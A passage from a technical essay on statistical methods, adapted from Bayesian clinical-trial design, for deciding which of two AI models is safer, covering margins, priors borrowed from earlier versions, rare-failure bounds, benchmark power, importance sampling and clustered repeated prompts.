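where D is the true gap, d is the margin, and z_θ and z_c are points on the standard normal curve. The first, z_θ, belongs to the probability P(better) that a winning score requires. With ρ = 0 and θ = 0.90, that probability is 0.90 and z_θ is 1.28. With ρ = ½, it is only just above 0.80, as the previous section showed, and z_θ is 0.84. The second, z_c, belongs to the chance of a decision that the developer wants: 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%.

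For failure rates of 15% and 30% with ρ = ½, the formula gives 96 trials per candidate for an 80% chance and 152 for a 90% chance. It leaves out the small probability that the apparent winner is worse by more than the margin. Including it raises the numbers to 98 and 153, about 2.5 and 4 times the 39 that the first algorithm gives. With ρ = 0, the formula gives 152 and 222.

The square of D − d in the denominator matters most when the true gap is close to the margin. Suppose X and Y fail 5% and 15% of the time and the developer runs 100 trials of each. The gap exceeds the margin by only 5 points, and the score passes 0.90 in about 63% of studies. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 trials per candidate, and raising it to 90% would take about 315. If the true gap equals the margin, no sample size is enough. With ρ = ½ and θ = 0.90, the chance of a decision approaches 20% as the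 number of trials grows.

All these figures assume a particular gap, which the developer doesn't know. Averaging over a prior for the gap accounts for this uncertainty, but the resulting probability of success has a ceiling. Muirhead and Şoaita (2012), in *On an Approach to Bayesian Sample Sizing in Clinical Trials*, call a trial successful if the posterior probability that the new drug is better passes a threshold, and they compute the probability of success before the trial starts. Even with unlimited patients, this can't exceed the prior probability that the drug is better. In their example, a drug for restless legs syndrome, 128 patients would give a conventional test 80% power to detect a 4-point improvement on a symptom scale. Under a vague prior centred on a 4-point improvement, the probability of success is 55% with 100 patients and can't exceed 69% with any number. They suggest judging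 a sample size by the share of this maximum it reaches, which is 79% for 100 patients.

The same ceiling applies to a choice between models. If the developer considers every failure rate from 0 to 20% equally likely for each candidate, the chance that two candidates differ by more than 5 points is 0.75², or 56%. Even unlimited trials would therefore produce a winner only 56% of the time.

### When the candidates are equally good

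A rule that often withholds a decision should at least do so when the treatments are equally effective. In a second set of simulations, Komaki and colleagues gave both treatments a response rate of 30%. The score for treatment A stayed at or below 0.90 in 92.4% of studies with 39 patients per arm and in 93.9% of those with 65.

The paper states that a lower figure is better here, which looks like a slip. When two treatments are equally good, the right outcome is to leave the choice to other factors, so a higher figure is better. Elsewhere, the paper treats a fall in this figure as a rise in wrong selections, which agrees with this reading.

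The percentages, 7.6% and 6.1%, also count only the studies in which A wins. When the candidates are equally good, B is just as likely to win by luck. The two can't both pass when ρ is ½, so their chances add, and the rule produces a winner in about 15% of studies with 39 patients per arm and 12% with 65.

The next table shows both kinds of performance. The first two rows come from the simulations, with the false selections doubled, and the other rows come from the normal approximation. In every row, ρ is ½, θ is 0.90 and the margin is 5 points.

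| Trials per candidate | Safer candidate passes (true rates 15% and 30%) | Either candidate passes (both rates 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 39 | 55% | 15% |
| 65 | 68% | 12% |
| 98 | 80% | 10% |
| 153 | 90% | 7% |
| 210 | 95% | 5% |

With the same 39 trials per candidate, a lead of two failures is enough to exceed the 5-point margin in Sargent and Goldberg's original rule. By the normal approximation, the safer candidate gets that lead in about 88% of studies when the true failure rates are 15% and 30%. But when both rates are 30%, one candidate still gets that lead about 71% of the time. The posterior rule makes a third fewer correct decisions but removes most of the false ones. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a false winner would do, since the developer may pay more for a model, or accept a less useful one, because of a safety advantage that doesn't exist.

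*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) describes a way to plan for both risks at once. The planner sets a maximum for the chance of declaring success when the treatment doesn't work (Bayesian type I error) and a minimum for the chance of declaring success when it does (Bayesian power), then chooses the smallest sample size that meets both. In the table, a developer who wants at most 5% false winners and at least 80% correct decisions needs about 210 trials per candidate, a number set by the limit on false winners. Raising θ would also reduce false winners, but it would leave more studies undecided.

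Regulators expect calculations of this kind for larger trials. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in trials of the effectiveness and safety of new drugs, which doesn't cover tests of AI models. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of the guidance, lists among its topics the choice of success criteria and the evaluation of operating characteristics, meaning how often a design reaches each decision under different assumptions about the truth. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) takes the guidance's central message to be that sponsors must justify a Bayesian design with explicit criteria, carefully chosen priors and an advance evaluation of its performance.

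Small Phase II studies can reasonably fall short of such sample sizes. According to *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, investigators run small early trials to get preliminary estimates for screening treatments and planning later trials, not to test hypotheses. A developer with no later study planned can't justify a small sample this way.

### Picking the lowest count needs far fewer trials

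Simon, Wittes and Ellenberg's rule, which picks the treatment with the best observed rate and never abstains, needs much smaller studies. Zhang and Hu computed the exact sizes that give it a 90% chance of picking the best treatment when the best leads by 15 points. For response rates of 20% and 35%, it needs 29 patients per arm with two arms, as Yap and colleagues planned, 44 with three and 52 with four. The total grows faster than the number of arms, from 58 patients to 132 to 208, because each added arm is another inferior treatment that could have the best observed rate by chance.

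With three or more candidates, the developer should look up pass rates rather than treat response rates as failure rates, because the comparison between one best option and several worse ones isn't symmetrical. If the safest candidate passes 85% of its trials and every rival passes 70%, Zhang and Hu give 26, 39 and 47 trials per candidate for two, three and four candidates.

For two candidates with these rates, picking the one with the lower count gives a 90% chance of choosing the safer one with 26 trials each, while the posterior rule with θ = 0.90 and ρ = ½ needs about 153 each for the same chance. The posterior rule needs more trials because it selects a candidate only when its lead is probably more than noise. Requiring even a small lead also raises the number of trials the classical rule needs. With response rates of 20% and 35%, Zhang and Hu need 57 patients per arm, instead of 29,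 for a 90% chance that the better treatment leads by at least three responses.

An undecided study still contains useful information about which candidate is safer. With 39 trials each and true failure rates of 15% and 30%, the candidate with fewer failures is the safer one about 95% of the time. If the developer instead applies the posterior rule and tosses a coin whenever the score falls short, they select the safer candidate only about 77% of the time. Even among these undecided studies, the candidate with fewer failures is the safer one in roughly 88%. A developer with no strong reason to prefer either candidate on other grounds should therefore use the failure count as the last tie-breaker instead of a coin toss.

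### What a prior can save

So far the priors have been flat. Komaki and colleagues present the ability to use earlier results as the main advantage of their design, because an informative prior counts as extra observations that nobody has to collect. Their tables repeat the calculations with a prior equivalent to 10 imaginary patients per arm.

Ten patients allow only response rates in steps of 10%, so these priors have a gap of either 10 or 20 points instead of the assumed 15. With ρ = 0 and γ* = 0.90, the averaging algorithm needs 8 to 11 fewer patients per arm when the prior gap is 10 points, which is about what one would expect from adding 10 imaginary patients. When the prior gap is 20 points, the saving is larger, at 29 to 31 per arm, because the prior exaggerates the difference between the treatments. For response rates of 25% and 10%, for example, the requirement falls from 94 to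 63.

The breast cancer reanalysis shows a larger saving. The original study, EORTC 75111-10114, compared a pair of targeted drugs with and without low-dose chemotherapy in older patients. The investigators expected 55% of patients to be alive without progression at six months with the chemotherapy and 40% without it, and used a margin of 10 points. Komaki and colleagues compare three calculations:

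| Design | Prior on the arm without chemotherapy | Score with 40 patients per arm | Patients per arm for a target of 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sargent–Goldberg | none | 0.81 | 40 |
| Bayesian | flat | 0.82 | 40 |
| Bayesian | Beta(26, 40) | 0.86 | 20 |

The first two rows agree because, in the normal approximation, Sargent and Goldberg's planning formula is the same expression as the posterior score for a study with exactly the expected result. But the original 0.81 is the long-run chance of choosing the better treatment, while the Bayesian 0.82 is the score of one typical study. The 0.81 also assumes that investigators use the original rule and that ambiguous results lead to the better treatment half the time. With θ = 0.80 and flat priors, only about 56% of studies with 40 patients per arm would exceed the threshold, by the same approximation as before.

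In the last row, the study is half as large because the prior adds 66 imaginary patients to one arm, more than three times the 20 real ones. The calculation uses the expected rates, not the trial's results, so it shows how the prior changes the plan but not whether the smaller study would have reached the right decision.

### What a wrong prior costs

Komaki and colleagues show the risk more clearly in simulations that kept the sample sizes at 39 and 65 per arm and added priors worth 10 to 50 imaginary patients per arm. The table shows how often the rule selected treatment A with the strongest priors, worth 50 patients per arm. The figures in the last three rows are 100 minus the published undecided percentages.

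| True response rates (A, B) | Prior response rates (A, B) | A selected, n = 39 | A selected, n = 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, 15% | flat prior | 54.6% | 68.4% |
| 30%, 15% | 30%, 15% | 83.4% | 88.7% |
| 30%, 15% | 50%, 35% | 81.0% | 86.9% |
| 30%, 15% | 30%, 20% | 64.9% | 77.2% |
| 30%, 15% | 30%, 10% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| 30%, 30% | flat prior | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| 30%, 30% | 30%, 20% | 13.2% | 10.8% |
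| 30%, 30% | 30%, 10% | 55.3% | 39.0% |

When A is better, all these priors make the rule select it more often, and the most exaggerated prior has the largest effect. Even a prior that sets both rates 20 points too high works well, because the gap between them is right. Judging from the first five rows alone, a strong prior would seem nearly always helpful.

In the last row, however, A and B are equally good, but the prior puts A 20 points ahead and carries as much weight as 50 patients per arm. With 39 real patients per arm, only 44.7% of studies remain undecided, and the rule selects A in the other 55.3%. For example, if 12 of 39 patients respond to each treatment, the score for A is still about 0.92, so the rule selects A. It can withhold a decision only if the results from the real patients favour B.

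Komaki and colleagues conclude that an error of around 10 points in the prior gap has little effect, but they urge caution when the prior outweighs the data. Even a weak prior does some harm if it is wrong enough. When the 20-point prior gap is given the weight of only 10 patients per arm, the rule selects A in 13.6% of studies with 39 patients per arm, compared with 7.6% with a flat prior.

### Borrowing from a previous model version

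A developer who tests a new version of a model usually has results for the old one, which could serve as a prior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for scoring language models, uses a flat prior and lists priors from past runs as a promising extension. It warns that such priors could reduce the number of samples needed but introduce hidden bias.

The simulation with equal treatments applies directly here. Suppose the old version of X failed 5 of 50 trials and the old version of Y failed 15 of 50, and the developer enters both results as priors at full weight. Since then, fine-tuning has raised X's failure rate from 10% to 30%, the same as Y's. With 39 new trials of each, the rule will still declare X the safer model about 55% of the time. The new test was meant to find out whether the update had changed anything, but by using the old results at full weight, the developer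 has largely assumed that it hadn't. This is less of a problem when drug trials borrow data on a standard treatment, because the drug is the same. A new version of a model may behave quite differently from the old one, even under the same name.

The developer can reduce this risk by discounting the old results. If each old trial counts as a fifth of a trial, the 50 old trials count as 10, and the chance of wrongly selecting X drops from 55% to 14%. The developer has to set the discount, like the margin, before the new results come in.

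A mixture prior adjusts the discount automatically, and Komaki and colleagues point readers to work on priors of this type. The developer puts half of the prior weight on the old result and half on a flat prior, then updates the weights by how probable the new data were under each. Suppose both new versions fail 12 of 39 trials. For X, 12 failures had a probability of only 0.0036 based on the old record of 5 failures in 50, compared with 0.025 under the flat prior. The weight on X's old record therefore falls from 50% to about 13%, and X's score falls from 0.92 to about 0.51, so the rule no longer selects it. If X had failed only 4 times, the weight on its old record would have risen to about 86%.

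Brutti and colleagues take a more cautious approach, requiring the result to hold for every prior in a class. In a survival trial they plan this way, the design requires 56 deaths before the analysis under a single prior, and 124 if up to 10% of that prior may be wrong in any way. An increase that large can exceed the reduction in sample size from borrowing.

They also distinguish two uses of a prior. A design prior describes what the planner expects and is used to set the sample size, while an analysis prior is combined with the study's data to give the posterior. A planner can use an optimistic design prior and a neutral analysis prior. For a new model version, the safest way to use old results is to guess the failure rates from them, choose the number of trials on that basis, and then analyse the new trials with a flat prior. If the guess is wrong, the study may be too small to settle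 the choice, but the old model's record can't determine the result.

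## What happens when unsafe outputs are rare?

Komaki and colleagues' tables cover rates from 5% to 50%, but strong models fail many safety tests less than 5% of the time. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for its new model Claude Fable 5.1 and several earlier ones. The four models on its claude.ai service helped with the harm in 0.46% to 1.46% of single harmful requests, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic also sent 300 harmful requests about elections to five models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation). Four of the models never failed, and the fifth failed once (a harmless rate of 99.67%).

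Failure rates are still high on some tests. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt failed to respond appropriately in 40% of cases. A developer could use the clinical tables to plan that test, but not the election test.

### Why a 5-point margin stops working

If two failure rates are both below 5%, they can't differ by more than 5 points. As trials accumulate, P(within) therefore approaches 1, P(better) and P(worse) approach 0, and the selection score approaches the tie weight:

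λ* → 0 + ρ × 1 = ρ.

With θ = 0.90 and enough trials, the rule approves either model if ρ is 1 and never selects a model if ρ is 0 or ½. In the latter two cases, a small study may still select a model by chance, but further testing will reverse that selection.

If X fails none of 1,000 trials and Y fails 30, it is practically certain that X is safer. But with d = 0.05, both models score about 0.50 when ρ = ½, and both pass when ρ = 1.

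The margin is working as intended, as it did for A and B, but few developers would dismiss a 3-point difference in a deployed model. A 3% failure rate produces 30,000 unsafe outputs per million requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that even a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once a day in a model that receives a million queries a day.

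A smaller margin could fix this, but to choose one, the developer would have to know roughly how low the failure rates are before testing. A margin of 0.25 percentage points would work for failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, but if the rates turn out to be 0.1% and 0.05%, the score will move towards ρ again.

### A margin on the ratio

A margin on the ratio of the two rates avoids this problem. Let m be the smallest ratio that matters to the decision, so that X counts as better only if Y's failure rate is more than m times X's. With the same notation as before,

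P(better) = Pr(p_Y > m × p_X) = ∫₀^(1/m) f_X(p) × [1 − F_Y(mp)] dp,

and the probability that each rate is at most m times the other is

P(within) = ∫₀¹ f_X(p) × [F_Y(mp) − F_Y(p/m)] dp,

where F_Y is 1 above one. The selection score is still P(better) + ρ × P(within). Setting m = 1 gives the same score as d = 0. With three or more candidates, the sampling method from earlier needs only one change: a candidate ties with the leader if its drawn rate is at most m times the lowest one.

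A ratio margin treats the difference between 1 and 2 failures in a billion the same as the difference between 1% and 2%. But the harm to users depends on the number of unsafe outputs, so a developer who can predict traffic may prefer an absolute margin, d, based on that traffic. If the developer expects a million requests and would accept 100 extra unsafe outputs in exchange for an otherwise better model, d is 100 in a million, or 0.01 percentage points. The developer can also require both margins, by counting a draw from the two posteriors as a win for X only if Y's failure rate is more than m times X's and more than d above it.

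### The number of failures settles the choice

When failures are rare and both candidates get the same number of trials, the score depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Each Beta posterior is then close to a gamma distribution, and a change in n stretches or shrinks both posteriors by the same factor, which cancels out in the ratio. With flat priors, if X fails x times and Y fails y times,

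P(better) ≈ Pr(at least x + 1 heads in x + y + 1 tosses),

for a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + m). The next table uses this formula to show how many failures Y must have before the rule selects X at θ = 0.90.

| Failures of X | No margin (m = 1) | m = 2, ρ = ½ | m = 2, ρ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | 17 | 20 |

These counts are the same whether each candidate gets 1,000 trials or 100,000. The number of trials matters only because it determines how many failures the developer is likely to see.

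The required number of trials follows from the same idea. The variance of a rare count is about equal to its mean, so the observed value of p_Y − m × p_X has a variance of about (p_Y + m² p_X)/n. If T is the true ratio p_Y/p_X, the sample-size formula from the previous section becomes

n ≈ (T + m²)/(T − m)² × (z_θ + z_c)²/p_X.

The first fraction and the z values do not depend on how rare failures are, so for a fixed true ratio, n grows in proportion to 1/p_X.

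Suppose X fails 0.5% of the time and Y fails 1%, with no margin and θ = 0.90. A typical study, with 5 failures for X and 10 for Y, reaches a score of about 0.90 with about 980 trials per candidate. For a 90% chance of passing, the developer needs about 3,900 trials per candidate, with roughly 20 failures for X and 39 for Y. If the failure rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the numbers of failures stay the same, but a typical study needs about 9,800 trials per candidate, and a 90% chance of passing requires about 39,000.

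A ratio margin further increases the number of trials needed. In Anthropic's single-request tests on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 0.47% and the earlier Claude Opus 5 had 1.46%, about three times as high. If those were the true rates and all trials were independent, about 1,300 trials per model would give a 90% chance of selecting Fable 5.1 without a margin. With m = 2 and ρ = 0, the developer would need about 8,100 per model. If the true ratio equals the margin, T − m is zero and no number of trials is enough.

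Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, prove a general result of this kind. Their example is a physician choosing between surgery and a new drug, each of which occasionally causes a life-threatening complication. They ask how much data the physician needs so that, if one complication rate is at least a given multiple of the other, the posterior means are very likely to show nearly that multiple. It is enough for the expected number of complications, n × p, to exceed a constant that depends on the prior and the required precision but not on how rare the complications are, and no weaker condition is enough. The best earlier result required n × p to grow as 1/p, so a rate ten times lower would need a hundred times as many trials.

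The theorem compares posterior means, so it supports the 1/p growth but not the particular numbers above. It also requires a prior density that behaves like a power of p near zero, as every Beta prior does. With a density proportional to e^(−1/p), which falls much faster as p approaches zero, the amount of data needed grows as 1/p² because the prior gives very low rates almost no probability.

Even with a Beta prior, an accurate estimate can take many trials if the prior contains many imaginary failures. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, the prior is equivalent to j failures and one pass, and the true failure rate is 1 in 12. After 4j real trials, the posterior mean is still at least twice the true rate, whatever the results. A developer who uses the full test record of an old, failure-prone model as the prior for a new one could have the same problem.

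### When one or both candidates never fail

If X never fails, the coin-toss formula with m = 1 simplifies to

P(better) ≈ 1 − (½)^(y+1).

This gives 0.75 if Y fails once, 0.875 if it fails twice and 0.94 if it fails three times. At θ = 0.90, if X has no failures, Y must therefore fail at least three times to satisfy the rule, whether each model gets 50 trials or 50,000. If each model in Anthropic's election test had 300 scored responses, the probability that one with no failures is safer than the one with a single failure is only 0.75.

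When neither candidate fails, equal numbers of trials give a score of 0.50, but unequal numbers can produce a winner. With flat priors,

P(better) = (n_X + 1)/(n_X + n_Y + 2).

If X passes all 2,000 of its trials and Y passes all 200 of its own, the probability that X has the lower failure rate is 2,001/2,202, or 0.91, and the rule selects X. The two records differ only in the number of tests. The probability follows correctly from the flat prior, which starts each failure rate at an average of 50% and needs many passes to bring it down. But choosing a model this way favors the one with more tests, so a vendor could win by running nine or ten times as many easy tests as a rival. The simplest protection is to give every candidate the same number of trials. If that isn't possible, the developer can treat two clean records as a tie.

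The prior also matters much more than it did for 5 failures against 15. The table shows the probability that X is safer under four priors, with no ratio margin. The first two columns of results assume the same large number of trials for each candidate.

| Prior for both candidates | 0 failures against 2 | 0 failures against 3 | 0 in 2,000 against 0 in 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
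| Beta(½, ½), the Jeffreys prior | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Beta(1, 99), averaging 1% | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Beta(3, 297), averaging 1% | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

At θ = 0.90, every column contains both selections and ties. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, adds only half an imaginary failure to each candidate, so real failures carry more weight and two are enough for a selection. Beta(1, 99) adds 98 more imaginary passes to each candidate than the flat prior does. This makes no difference when candidates have equal numbers of trials, but it narrows the contrast between 2,000 trials and 200.

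The Beta(3, 297) prior has opposite effects in the two situations. It adds three imaginary failures to each candidate, which makes a real difference of two or three failures count for less. But at an expected failure rate near 1%, X would have about 20 failures in 2,000 trials and Y only 2 in 200, so a clean record is much stronger evidence of safety for X than for Y.

Each of these priors is defensible for a model that seldom fails. A developer can choose two or three of them before the test, calculate the score under each, and select a model only if they all lead to the same choice.

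### What a clean record rules out

If a model passes every test, a developer can put an upper bound on its failure rate without comparing it with another model. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

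Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, recommends that laboratories report this bound instead of just saying that they saw no harmful outputs. The bound is 0.57% for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, and 0.14% for 2,100 prompts. In Anthropic's election test, it is about 1% for a model with no failures in 300 trials and 1.6% for the model with one failure. A developer can compare the bound with a safety bar, which is an absolute limit on the failure rate, but can't use it to choose between two models that had no failures in the same number of trials, because their bounds are equal.

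Kaur calls the chance that a model passes every trial despite its true failure rate the false-certification probability. It depends strongly on how rare failures are:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
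| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

With two candidates, the developer may learn even less. If X fails 0.05% of the time and Y fails 0.1%, each will pass all 520 of its trials in about 46% of studies. The posterior rule with flat priors, no margin and θ = 0.90 will correctly select X in only about 1% of studies.

A clean record doesn't show how a model will behave in conditions that the test didn't cover. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

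### Can existing test suites tell two models apart?

Kaur also calculated the power of eight published test suites to detect the difference between two models with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of test results and applied a one-sided test at the 5% level. The power is 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100), the largest suite. When the failure rates are 8% and 4%, half of the suites have adequate power.

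To detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test at the 5% level, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. With θ = 0.95 and no margin, the sample-size formula for the posterior rule also gives 3,679 for an 80% chance of a decision. Switching to a Bayesian calculation doesn't by itself reduce the number of prompts, because with flat priors and enough failures, a posterior probability above 0.95 is nearly equivalent to significance at the one-sided 5% level. At θ = 0.90, the posterior rule requires only about 2,700 prompts per model because its standard of evidence is lower.

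A small test can also suggest a difference that isn't there. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studied models that train on their own outputs. In a 10-prompt test, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 percentage points during training, which matched earlier reports that such training erodes safety. But a change on one prompt is enough to produce a drop of that size, and a 50-prompt test did not confirm it. The paper concludes only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, which leaves open whether safety declined.

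### How much a clean run should change a belief

The power of a test and the value of a clean result are different things, and Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks overlook the second. Suppose someone is unsure whether a model's failure rate is p or half of p. A clean run of n trials multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

For p = 1%, 520 clean trials lower the odds by a factor of about 14. That is substantial evidence, even though the test has only 22.6% power to compare two models. For p = 0.1%, the same number of clean trials lowers the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. The next table gives Kaur's calculations of the number of clean trials needed to meet three standards of evidence.

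| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-certification probability below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds 10 times lower | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds 100 times lower | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs those odds to fall by a factor of 100. If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds when the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about such rare harms instead of building larger benchmarks.

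Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has one failure. At p = 1% and 520 trials, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence, which Kaur presents as a point in favour of benchmarks. But someone who believes in a 1% rate expects about five failures in 520 trials, so both results are evidence for the lower rate, and it isn't surprising that the clean run is stronger evidence. A single failure counts against the model only when p is below about 0.27%, and it carries more evidence than a clean run when p is below about 0.13%. At p = 0.01%, it carries about 26 times as much.

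### A sharper test instead of a longer one

A candidate's failure rate, treated as fixed so far, also depends on the attack, the judge and the threat model, all of which a developer can change. For a developer with a limited budget, Kaur's most useful argument is that a test's value depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to it.

Kaur gives the example of an adaptive red-team campaign, in which the attackers adjust each prompt to the model's previous answers. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. A developer would need about 4,400 clean trials to get the same evidence from a fixed set of prompts that draws unsafe outputs from unsafe models 0.1% of the time and from safe ones 0.05% of the time. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe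 ones, even five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than that single one. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. A developer can't distinguish these cases using an attack success rate measured on one model.

When an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, the prompts aren't independent, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. The developer also needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, to measure how often the campaign succeeds against unsafe models. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rates against them.

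A stronger attack can also reduce the number of trials needed to compare two candidates. If it raises their failure rates from 0.5% and 1% to 5% and 10%, the number of trials needed for a 90% chance of reaching a decision falls from about 3,900 per candidate to about 360. But an attack can be too strong. Failure rates of 99% and 99.5% require as many trials as rates of 1% and 0.5%, because passes are then rare. The gain also depends on the same candidate being safer under both attacks.

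A more sensitive judge can also raise the measured failure rate by counting borderline outputs as unsafe. The developer then measures a broader kind of failure, and if the extra unsafe labels are mistakes, they can outnumber the real failures.

Kaur states several limits to these results. The mathematics is elementary, and the rule of three dates from 1983. The power figures use assumed failure rates because laboratories publish few real ones, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the conclusion that current suites are adequate for failure rates of 1% but not 0.01%. The eight suites also don't all measure the same thing, since XSTest's 250 safe prompts test for over-refusal and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. The campaign success rates are invented for illustration, and a developer would find the rate against safe models especially hard to estimate. All the calculations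 assume roughly independent trials, but related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

Kaur also names a result that would move the boundary: an adaptive method whose cost grows more slowly than 1/p as failures become rarer.

### Sampling rare failures on purpose

Angell and colleagues don't claim such a result, but they do reduce the number of samples considerably with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and correct for the change by weighting each one:

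estimated failure rate = average of [h × P_original/P_unsafe],

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the two P's are the probabilities of that answer under the two versions. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe version therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure.

Angell and colleagues tested this on five open models with 313 harmful queries. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per query mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and across several tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It can estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include no failures about 95% of the time.

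Their results also show that testing one answer per query can miss most of the queries a model sometimes answers harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave only their most likely answer, both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. After 10,000 random samples per query, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%.

A developer can't put weighted results directly into the posterior rule, because a Beta posterior needs whole failures and passes. With enough weighted failures, the developer can reasonably treat each estimate as normally distributed around the true rate and calculate P(better) from the estimates and their standard errors. The comparison may still be unfair if X's unsafe version reveals most of X's possible failures while Y's misses some of Y's. Weighted estimates are unbiased in theory, but with a limited sample they will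 usually be too low when the unsafe version seldom produces some of the original model's failures.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. Their method uses the model's internal representations to estimate which partly written answers are more likely to end in the rare failure, and periodically moves the sampling budget to those answers. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks with small and large models.

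Both methods need access to a model's internals, which a developer has when comparing its own checkpoints. A buyer who can only send prompts to a vendor's model has to find an attack that elicits unsafe outputs more often, or run a number of trials that grows as 1/p.

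## Are repeated samples and shared prompts independent trials?

Every formula so far treats trials as independent, both within a candidate and between candidates, as Komaki and colleagues do for patients and treatments. But safety testers often send the same prompt to a model several times, write many prompts from one template, and give every candidate the same prompts.

Repeating prompts and sharing them between candidates have opposite effects on the selection score. Repeating a prompt makes the posterior too narrow, because the results partly duplicate each other. Sharing prompts can make it too wide, because some of the variation affects both candidates alike and cancels out when their results are compared.

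### What a repeated sample is worth

A model responds unsafely to some prompts nearly every time and to others almost never. The intraclass correlation (ICC), with each prompt treated as a class, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. The ICC is 0 when the model has the same failure rate on every prompt, and repeating a prompt is then as informative as sending a new one. It is 1 when the model either always fails or always passes on each prompt, so a second sample from the same prompt adds no information.

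*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Kish proposed for surveys in 1965. The design effect is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the observations were independent. With m samples per prompt (m no longer means the ratio margin of the previous section),

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

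The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. If a developer sends 100 prompts 10 times each and the ICC is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 trials provide as much information as about 182 independent ones. However many times the developer repeats the same 100 prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.5, or 200.

The effective size approaches that ceiling slowly. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many judgments a single cluster needs for a target effective size. Applied to each of the 100 prompts, the rearranged formula gives 300 trials in total for an effective size of 150 and 1,900 for 190.

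Treating repeated samples as independent can change the decision. Suppose X fails 80 of 1,000 trials and Y fails 150 of 1,000, with a 5-point margin and a separate set of 100 prompts for each candidate. If the trials are treated as independent, P(better) is 0.92, which is enough to select X at θ = 0.90 even with a tie weight of 0. With an effective sample size of 182 per candidate, P(better) is only 0.73.

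False winners also become more common. If two candidates are equally safe and there is no margin, a threshold of 0.90 produces a winner in 20% of studies with independent trials. With a design effect of 5.5, the share rises to about 58% if the developer ignores the clustering.

### How strong the clustering is in practice

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two ways of giving a reviewer's comments to a coding model. Seven models each attempted 36 tasks 13 times under each method, giving 468 pairs per model. For one model's correctness, the intraclass correlation (ICC) of the paired differences reached 0.95, which gives a design effect of 12.4. For another model's output length, the ICC was 0.78, so the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. Lamberti discarded a pilot sample-size calculation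 because it treated all the pairs as independent, and based the analysis on the 36 tasks instead.

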